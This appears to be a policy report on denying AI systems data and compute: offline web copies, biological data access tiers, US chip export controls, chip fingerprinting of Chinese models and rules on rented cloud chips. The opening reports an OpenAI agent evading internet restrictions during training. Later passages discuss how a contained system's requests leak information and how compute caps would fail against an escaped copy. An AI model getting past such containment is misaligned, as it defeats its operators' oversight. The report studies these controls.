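Giving a system a stored copy of data contains it only if the machines around it have no other way out. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

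How much usefulness is lost depends on the task. If the operator replaces the system's entire offline copy of the web every 30 days, the system sees pages as they were 15 days earlier, on average. That hardly matters for a textbook or a court judgment, but it makes a share price useless, and the system might miss an urgent warning about a software fault. The copy also lacks most pages that websites create on request, such as the train connections between two towns on a given day. Work in mathematics loses little. The systems in Epoch AI's test on Erdős's conjectures had only an offline library of papers, and GPT-6 Astra still settled some of the problems.

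OpenAI's example therefore applies only partly to a deployed system. A model in training can learn to fill in an order form in a simulated shop, but a customer who asks a deployed system to order printer paper wants the paper to arrive. The operator could allow a connection to one approved supplier, but the system would then have a live channel again, which the operator would have to guard.

More frequent updates make the system's data less out of date. A separate machine can download pages from a fixed list without passing anything from the system to the outside. But if the system can ask for new pages, its requests carry information out, and having a person check each request slows the work down.

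The companies that have cut off live internet access report substantial disruption to their work. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". After an earlier incident, it had paused its most advanced models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, and then staff reviewed the other workloads one at a time. Anthropic restricted live access across its internal evaluations in October. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations* reported that the company moved some public evaluations offline and gave up others.

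Physically separating a data centre from the internet, known as air-gapping, would cost even more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whose remarks appear in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said that a company would have to station research teams at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the added security would be worth it. Air-gapping is easier for a company that only wants to run a finished model, because this takes only a few dozen chips, which fit in one room and need far fewer staff.

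The operator can also filter an offline copy before the system sees any of it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their 550 billion tokens of training data in about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and a stored library of the same size would take about as long. With the live web, the operator has to judge each page when the system requests it, and the page may have changed since the last visit.

O'Brien and colleagues also see a use for filtered models' ability to read material left out of their training. An operator could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users, such as a vaccine laboratory, while everyone else gets the same model without it. The researchers also note that a search tool adds little danger if a person could use it just as well without the model. This is more reassuring about malicious users than about the system itself, which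 could act on what it finds.

### Who may hold the data

Filtering and offline copies restrict one system, but other developers can still train on whatever is public. The problem is most serious for specialised biological models, which learn from measurements such as genetic sequences and laboratory results instead of prose. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that if a developer leaves dangerous data out of a model's training but the data remains on the web, others can fine-tune the model with it.

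*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes assigning each biological dataset a Biosecurity Data Level according to its risk and controlling access accordingly. Co-author Jaspreet Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but that scientists should stop putting such data online where people can download it anonymously. Pannu added that there is no expert guidance yet on which data poses a serious risk, so some leading developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

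A companion proposal, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), covers the finished tools. It comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The framework would match access to each tool's level of risk, and it gives guidance on verifying users' identities and judging whether they are legitimate. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes the two proposals as complementary. Restricting tools does little if anyone can train a replacement on open data. A model trained on restricted data also carries much of what it learned, so opening it to all would undo most of the benefit of restricting the data.

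Large amounts of biological data are already public, so new controls would come too late for that data. Yassif, writing for NTI, would therefore focus on the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years to train stronger models. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which discusses a report by the US National Academies, lends this some support. It says that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, and that the appearance of new data is an early sign of what models will soon be able to do. If the data does not exist yet, whoever pays for the experiments can set the terms for access before anyone has a copy.

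Supporters of open science worry that data access controls would delay research, especially in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how such controls would have applied to data from the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers began designing from it within days. If developers had needed to wait two weeks for approval to use the genome, vaccine design could have started two weeks later.

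Yassif rejects an all-or-nothing approach and would match protections to the risk of each kind of data. Supporters of the *Science* proposal want governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, goes further and argues that controlled access "makes opening data safe". American federal data is scattered across many repositories, and Judd worries that AI models can now combine it in ways nobody planned for. With graded access, the government could bring the data together and give researchers more than they have today.

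Judd's reply is persuasive for planned research, where a scientist can apply months ahead. It is less persuasive in an outbreak, when the data is new, its risk level is uncertain and hundreds of laboratories want it at once. An emergency exemption would speed up access, but it would also loosen the controls just when data on a dangerous pathogen is spreading most widely.

Nobody yet knows how much these controls would improve safety. Yassif leaves open whether they need to cover only data on human pathogens or much broader collections, and how much they would hinder ordinary science depends heavily on the answer. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that restricting a narrow category of data could gain meaningful time, but concedes that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm it. The filtering experiments can't replace that work because they tested language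 models' knowledge of biology, not whether a specialised model could design anything.

### Why data is harder to withhold than chips

Data theft is harder to notice than the theft of a chip, because a thief can copy a dataset and leave the original in place. The owner may never notice. The copy is also easy to carry. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so the 305 million tokens in the fine-tuning attack would take up a little over a gigabyte, which fits on a cheap memory stick. All 550 billion training tokens would fit on one large hard disk.

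Any number of people can use the same data at once, whereas a chip does one job at a time. Data also does not wear out, although some of it becomes outdated.

Data and chips differ most when something leaks. Suppose that 200 institutions each hold some chips and a copy of a sensitive dataset, and that each has a 1% chance per year of losing what it holds. In an average year, about 1% of the chips go missing, which is a small loss. But the chance that at least one copy of the dataset leaks is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and one leaked copy can supply everybody. With ten holders, that chance falls to about 10%. Limiting the number of copies therefore reduces the risk of a leak more than asking each holder to be a little more careful.

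No one can undo a data leak. A government that discovers smuggled chips can seize them or stop the next shipment, but the owner of a leaked dataset cannot find the copies on private disks. Likewise, a developer who releases an open-weight model containing dangerous knowledge cannot take it back.

An archive can avoid handing out copies of its data by running researchers' programs on the data and returning only the results. This works well for statistics but less well for training AI, because the result is a model that retains part of the data, and the archive has to decide whether to release it.

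It is easier to keep data from one contained system than from the whole world. If a hazardous dataset leaks onto the web, a system with only a filtered offline copy of the web still cannot reach it. But the system's users can, and they can supply the missing information by pasting in a document or another model's answer. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, a single abstract was enough.

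## What have export controls on AI chips achieved?

The largest attempt so far to withhold compute began in October 2022, when the United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. It used *export controls*, laws that require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) gives the official purpose as restraining China's military modernisation. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* describes a wider aim of keeping China from catching up in AI. Four years later, China has a small share of the world's AI chips, but its best models are only months behind the American ones.

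### How a chip comes under the rules

American export rules rate a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, 1,979 trillion a second, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length stops a seller from lowering a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different precision.

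In 2022 a chip needed a licence for China only if it rated at least 4,800 on this scale and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a rating of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made the A800 and the H800 for Chinese customers. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and the H100, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell them without a licence.

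In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls for the Commerce Department, dropped the link-speed test and added one for *performance density*, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

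The density test stops buyers from getting around the limit with many smaller chips. If a manufacturer divided the H100's 814 square millimetres among four small chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is below 4,800. But area and performance would shrink together, so the density would still be 15,800 / 814, or about 19, and all four chips would need a licence. The manufacturer would have to make ten pieces to get the TPP of each below 1,600, and the buyer would lose much of the speed in passing data between them.

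BIS also created a lower band, which Mondaq calls a "grey zone", where a seller must notify the government before shipping and the government may refuse the sale. The band starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just outside the band, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sale to China |
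|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Free until the rule of October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Free until April 2025, allowed again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Allowed under licence since the winter of 2025–26 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Barred |

The H20 does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed but reads its memory faster, so it can match an H100 at generating a model's answers. The H20 can also be used to train models. Tencent said it trained Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, on H20s.

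### Why the rules kept changing

The government tightened the rules each time buyers or sellers found a way around them. In 2023, BIS added the density test and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries through which chips might reach China. It also barred sales in third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Without that clause, a Chinese company could have ordered through a foreign subsidiary.

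In December 2024 the US government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and additional chipmaking tools. Until then, Chinese firms could buy the memory abroad and mount it beside their own processors. These restrictions appear to have worked better than most, because Epoch AI now identifies memory as the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production, even with the foreign memory the company had stockpiled.

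The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious step. Earlier rules left much of the world uncontrolled, and chips sold there could be re-exported to China. According to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025), the new rule therefore required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes its exceptions. Buyers in the United States' closest allies needed no individual licence, and many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap. Any single buyer could also receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year (a combined TPP of 26.9 million). The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

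Companies never had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, shortly before the main deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule because it said the rule would burden American companies and strain relations with friendly countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the older restrictions on China stayed in force. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the formal repeal came only in November 2026, as part of a new rule that extends the controls to chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

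In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by then. The government relented in July. Nvidia had argued that a ban only pushed customers towards other suppliers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* (2025) reports that the company still maintained in August that the controls "didn't slow China". The ban is weak evidence for that claim because it lasted only about three months and Chinese developers could keep using the chips they already had. Nvidia also had billions of dollars in sales at stake. China then imposed its own restrictions on importing the H20.

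In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the shipments had to take a roundabout route that let the United States collect a 25% tariff. But testimony in July 2026 described H200 exports to China as "minimal".

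### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI chips range from 5% to about 15%, mostly because they count different things. The estimates use the same unit, the H100-equivalent, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate of China's share. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. This excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later used customs records to estimate that about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. ChinaTalk included smuggled and rented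 chips and put the Chinese total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. That would be 13 or 14% of the world total, which is about 20 million if Google's 5 million are roughly a quarter of it, as Epoch AI's count implies.

| What the estimate includes | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or that China made, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| Chips delivered to China since 2022, from customs and production records | About 10% |
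| Chips in China, smuggled chips and rented chips abroad | 13 or 14% |

A second writer at ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute China's AI services need, and reached 2.8 million without having seen the first result. He calls his method less precise and admits that both figures could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an older Epoch AI estimate of roughly 15% for China.

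The number of chips China acquired in any one year is even less certain. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own factories, and about 660,000 more through smuggling, about 480,000 of them in 2025. The smuggled total could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

According to one forecast, China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, in 2026, with a likely range of 150,000 to 600,000. The central estimate is equivalent to between 700,000 and 800,000 H100s. Legal imports of the H200 would supply 60% of the total. If those imports stayed minimal for the rest of the year and nothing else changed, the total would fall to about 130,000 B300s. The Institute for Progress estimated that American companies were on course to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in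 2026, according to Feith's essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank.

Counting chips in H100-equivalents understates China's ability to run AI models. The H20s that China had imported by April 2025 count as 220,000 H100s. Based on the H20's rated speed, that is nearly 1.5 million chips, which together can read memory as fast as about 1.75 million H100s.

The controls are also not the only cause of the gap. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. Since 2025, China's own import restrictions have also kept out some chips that the US would have allowed. The price of smuggled chips is the best sign that the controls do restrict supply. These chips can sell for one and a half to two times what the server maker charges,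 and buyers wouldn't pay that if they could get enough chips legally.

### Short of chips for users

Chinese companies have felt the shortage most when running their models for the public. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections were becoming common by mid-2025. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, acknowledged complaints that its new Kimi K2 model was very slow, and DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem. A year later, Moonshot had to put new subscribers to Kimi K3 on a waiting list, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

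Chinese developers have partly made up for their shortage of chips by releasing their models with open weights. When a company lacks the chips to serve its customers, firms abroad can run the model for those customers on chips that those firms may legally buy.

### A short lag

China's disadvantage in model quality looks small. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which come largely from Chinese companies, have been four months behind the best models of any kind. AISI tested two Chinese models on cyber tasks and found them four to seven months behind the leaders. The true lag may be longer, because comparisons of released models leave out any system that an American company has finished but not released.

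A simple calculation shows why the lag is surprising. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows by a factor g each year, and a follower uses the same methods but has only 1/R as much compute. The follower then reaches any given level later by

lag in years = ln R / ln g

If g is 4, and the leader has 72% of the world's AI compute against China's 10%, then R is about 7 and the lag should be 17 months. Counting the chips China rents and smuggles lowers R to about 5 and the lag to 14 months. With the same g, a lag of four to seven months would mean that the leader had only 1.6 to 2.2 times as much compute as the follower.

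One explanation is that compute matters less than supporters of the controls assumed. Chinese developers can read published methods, learn from the outputs of American models and make their own training more efficient. The other explanation is that restricted chips got past the controls, so the compute available for training is less unequal than national totals suggest. The developers' own accounts suggest that compute matters a lot. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it said the model trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro because it had used less compute for initial training, and that it planned to use more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

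National chip totals are also a poor guide to how much compute goes into a single training run. American companies use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. A Chinese company can come closer to the leaders than China's total suggests if it puts a larger share of its chips into one model, but its customers then wait longer for answers.

### The claim about Blackwell chips

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small research group called Unemployment Labs, published evidence that restricted chips had got past the export controls. He examined six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, and concluded that the companies had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips to create them.

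DePue's method relies on the pseudo-random numbers that software fills a model with before training. The software generates them from a single starting number, the *seed*, and divides the work among many parallel workers, whose number depends on the chip. Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 workers, the first worker's first three numbers go in positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers, the same numbers go in positions 1, 41 and 81.

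Training changes most of these numbers but leaves some unchanged, such as the values for symbols that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduce the unchanged numbers. The layouts are easy to tell apart because the chips have different numbers of processing units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Hopper chips, including the H100, have 132, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version.

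He then tested the results on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers, and an H100 failed to reproduce them. For DeepSeek's older V3 model, the H100 succeeded and the B300 failed. A rented GB200, another Blackwell version, reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested from Kimi K3. Barik reports that the method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

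An AMD chip with half its units switched off can produce layouts that look like the Blackwell ones. DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash by checking values that Nvidia and AMD chips round differently. Of the 377 such values that survived, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models, since a company would have had to disable the same number of units on every chip. AMD's chip is also restricted, so its use would still mean that barred hardware had reached a Chinese developer.

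There is strong evidence that Blackwell chips generated V4-Flash's starting numbers, and somewhat weaker evidence for the other models. But a developer could have generated the starting numbers on one machine and trained the model on another. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the group as saying that the fingerprint "supports, without proving" the inference that developers also trained the models on Blackwell chips.

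The numbers also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. A Chinese company could have rented them abroad, which Tom's Hardware believed was legal at the time, so the finding doesn't prove smuggling or any other violation of the law.

Outside checks were still limited in mid-November. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed his results, but he didn't name them, and both companies compete with the developers in question. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code lacked data for two of the six models.

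American officials had already made similar accusations. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Blackwell chips and used others in Thailand. Neither official published technical evidence. DePue's findings fit both accounts but can't confirm the locations.

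DePue's estimate of the number of chips may matter more than the fingerprints, although he has little confidence in it. He estimates that the models came from five training runs, which together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips (range 7,000 to 22,000). That is equivalent to around 30,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate. Controls could therefore stop China from getting most chips and still fail to prevent these runs.

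### What would settle it

Both explanations can be true at once. Finding out how much each contributes requires measuring the compute that went into a model and tracing where the chips came from.

The compute used to train a model shows how efficient its developer is, regardless of who owned the chips. It can be estimated as 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Anyone can count N for an open-weight model, but the developer has to publish D. If a Chinese model matched an American one with a fifth of the training compute, better methods or training on another model's outputs would explain the result, even if every chip was smuggled. The Chinese developer must have had access to enough chips if the two models used about the same amount of compute. This comparison is hard to make because developers in both countries are secretive, and the leading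 American companies rarely publish either N or D.

The best evidence of where the chips came from would be purchase records, rental contracts and logs from the computers that did the training. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) covers the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's site and finds that few developers volunteer what hardware they used for training. Fingerprints help only while developers leave them in place. DePue found none in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek used different hardware or software, or deliberately removed the fingerprints.

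Comparing Chinese companies is another way to test how much access to the newest chips matters. According to Soha, the newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still carried traces of the older Hopper chips. Access matters a good deal if these companies fall behind the four that used Blackwell, on models of similar size and training budget, and little if they keep pace. However, nine companies is a small sample, and a company can make up for older chips by using more of them.

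The November 2026 rule on rented chips could become a natural experiment. If rented compute has kept the lag short, the lag should grow once Chinese companies lose access to it. The effect would be delayed, because a model released in early 2027 may have finished training before the rule took effect. If the lag has not grown by the end of 2027, either compute matters less than expected or the companies have found other chips, and telling which would again require evidence about the hardware.

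### One system among millions of chips

Export controls have limited the number of people Chinese models can serve much more clearly than they have limited the models' capabilities. Similarly, removing chips from a server reduces how many answers it can produce without making those answers worse.

A single AI system uses far too little computing power for controls of this kind to catch. Moonshot recommends at least 64 H20s for running Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. Those chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 152,000. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). One copy of the model therefore needs little more than 1% of that amount. The threshold makes sense for a government worried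 about large training runs and mass services, but it would be useless against a single copy that had escaped its operators.

Smuggling to China grew because dealers made money from it and Chinese law allowed them to sell the chips openly. A contained AI system has no such market. Its operators can also count their machines every day, while BIS has to rely largely on what sellers and customers report.

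The H20 could be exported because the thresholds measured only arithmetic performance, and an operator's cap on an AI system's compute could fail in the same way. If the cap allowed a system the TPP of one H100, six H20s would fit under it. Together they read memory about seven times as fast as the H100, so they could generate far more text.

The H20 and H200 decisions also show how hard it is to keep a limit when relaxing it is profitable. The American government reversed its H20 restriction within about three months, even though it considered the restriction a matter of national security. The company operating a contained AI system may earn money from every additional chip it lets the system use, and it can raise its own cap without asking anyone.

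## Can computing power be denied when it can be rented?

A company can use a chip without owning it. With *remote access*, the chip stays in someone else's data centre, and the customer sends it work over a network and receives the results. The American export controls on AI chips dealt with goods that cross a border. When a Chinese company rented an Nvidia chip in Malaysia, the chip went to Malaysia and only data went to China.

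BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The American law firm WilmerHale quotes this advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The October 2023 ban on sales "for an entity" with headquarters in China left unclear whether a chip that a Malaysian company buys and rents to a Chinese one is "for" the Chinese company, as National Law Review (2026) points out.

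Chinese companies used this gap. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists several deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Blackwell chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In May 2026, Tan called such arrangements perfectly legal.

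### How much of China's compute is rented?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented foreign computing supplies 1 million of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents of AI compute in 2026 (22%) and will supply 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32%) by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays these figures from the South China Morning Post. Rentals would therefore provide more than 40% of the compute that China adds in 2027.

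The institute reached its totals by adding up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. The rented share therefore depends on all four estimates, each of which is uncertain. The institute also called for tighter limits on cloud access, so its 2027 figure presumably describes what would happen without them.

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a similar amount of rented compute for November 2026, about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, but estimates that this is only a fifth of China's total. That implies a total of around 6 million, well above the institute's 4.6 million. In April ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third, but lowered it after building a new model of China's compute. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

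Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk estimates the rented share at a third when counting only the compute that could train the most advanced models. Three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

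### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule regulates hardware suppliers rather than banning rental. They now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

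An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them cross the new threshold. So do 223 of Nvidia's B300s, which fit in four 72-chip racks. The threshold is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. The combined TPP of Tencent's 15,000 rented chips is about 45 times the threshold.

An operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing the work among several linked buildings. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule adds together the compute of "linked data centres", meaning those whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

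The duty also continues after the chips arrive. If an operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. This applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator who had no part in importing them. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that anyone who supplies chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

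Enforcement relies mostly on *know-your-customer checks*, in which a seller establishes who a buyer is and who owns it. A chip supplier must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. The supplier must also consider the customers' customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as explaining that the rule covers a company from outside the listed countries that rents the chips and then trains models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one.

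The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight count the United Arab Emirates as a sixth addition, whereas Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes that country's treatment as carried over from changes made in July.

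Data centres that already provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that applying by then is not enough. BIS has not defined "significant" or said how it will judge applications, and it is unclear what happens to an operator whose application is still pending at the deadline. Some operators may well be in that position, since ChinaTalk describes BIS as remarkably slow at processing licences.

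### What stays outside

A Chinese company can still rent as many chips as it likes in Virginia. The export rules apply when someone sends goods abroad or transfers them within a foreign country, and renting a chip in an American data centre involves neither. Tan warned before the rule appeared that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese customers towards American ones. ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with this gap, but the gap was still open when the rule took effect.

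The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS, and the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. But the same chips can run both kinds of system. DayOne, which runs the two largest of the Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. That customer could legitimately use many of the chips there to recommend videos, but an inspector would need to see what the machines are running to know that they do nothing else.

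Small rentals are mostly exempt too. However, BIS now says that its 2023 rule always covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's compute, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review calls this retroactive. On BIS's reading, a small data centre well below the new threshold could still need a licence, and suppliers may already have broken the rule with some rentals that looked legal in May 2026.

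The table shows how all this applies to a Chinese company that rents H100s. In cases where the table doesn't give the size of the data centre, the company uses less than half of the centre's compute.

| Rental | Does supplying the chips need a licence? |
|---|---|
| 800 chips in one Japanese data centre | Yes |
| 700 chips in one Japanese data centre | No |
| 700 chips in a Japanese data centre that has only 1,000 | Yes, on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |
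| 400 chips in each of two linked Japanese data centres | Yes |
| 400 chips in each of two unconnected Japanese data centres | No |
| 400 chips in a Japanese data centre where another Chinese company also rents 400 | Unclear |
| 5,000 chips in Japan, used only to recommend videos | No, if the supplier reports it |
| 5,000 chips in Virginia | No |

A determined customer could exploit the case of the unconnected data centres by renting 700 H100s from each of ten suppliers. That would give it 7,000 chips, slightly more than the average training run used in DePue's estimate for the six Chinese models. Training one model across distant sites is difficult, but Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that the methods have matured rapidly since 2023. Software that joined the ten sites might make them "linked" under the rule, but the suppliers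 would not necessarily know about one another.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

The legal doubt arises because the 2018 law behind the controls covers exports, and renting out a computer is a service. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the law authorises every part of the rule. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access, which suggests it thought existing law was not enough.

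The rule seems easiest to defend where hardware is still being transferred. Governments often restrict exports according to what the buyer will do with the product. Tan, writing before the rule, thought BIS could already restrict foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip licences. It is harder to defend requiring an operator to obtain a licence for chips that stay in the same building under the same owner. WilmerHale observe that BIS did not identify which existing prohibition those 90-day licences would lift. An operator who challenged the rule could also cite BIS's own earlier advice against the agency.

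The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of this doubt by redefining exports to include remote access. It would also allow, but not require, BIS to regulate rentals inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. In July 2026 Chip Briefing predicted that the Senate was likely to approve the bill, but it had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

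### Whether to close the gap

The main argument for controlling rentals is that banning the sale of chips to Chinese companies makes little sense if those companies can rent the same computing power. Tan gives two others. A Chinese company that cannot rent has more reason to want the chips that the United States is willing to sell, which strengthens the American position in negotiations. American developers also have an interest in denying their Chinese competitors the machines they would use to catch up.

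One argument for allowing rentals is that they let the United States see what Chinese developers are doing. American cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor their customers' work, but they technically can, and American law lets intelligence agencies collect information from them about foreigners abroad. This argument is much stronger for data centres in the United States than for those in Johor. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because American agencies can see less there. The November rule therefore restricts the rentals that are hardest to observe while still allowing the most visible ones.

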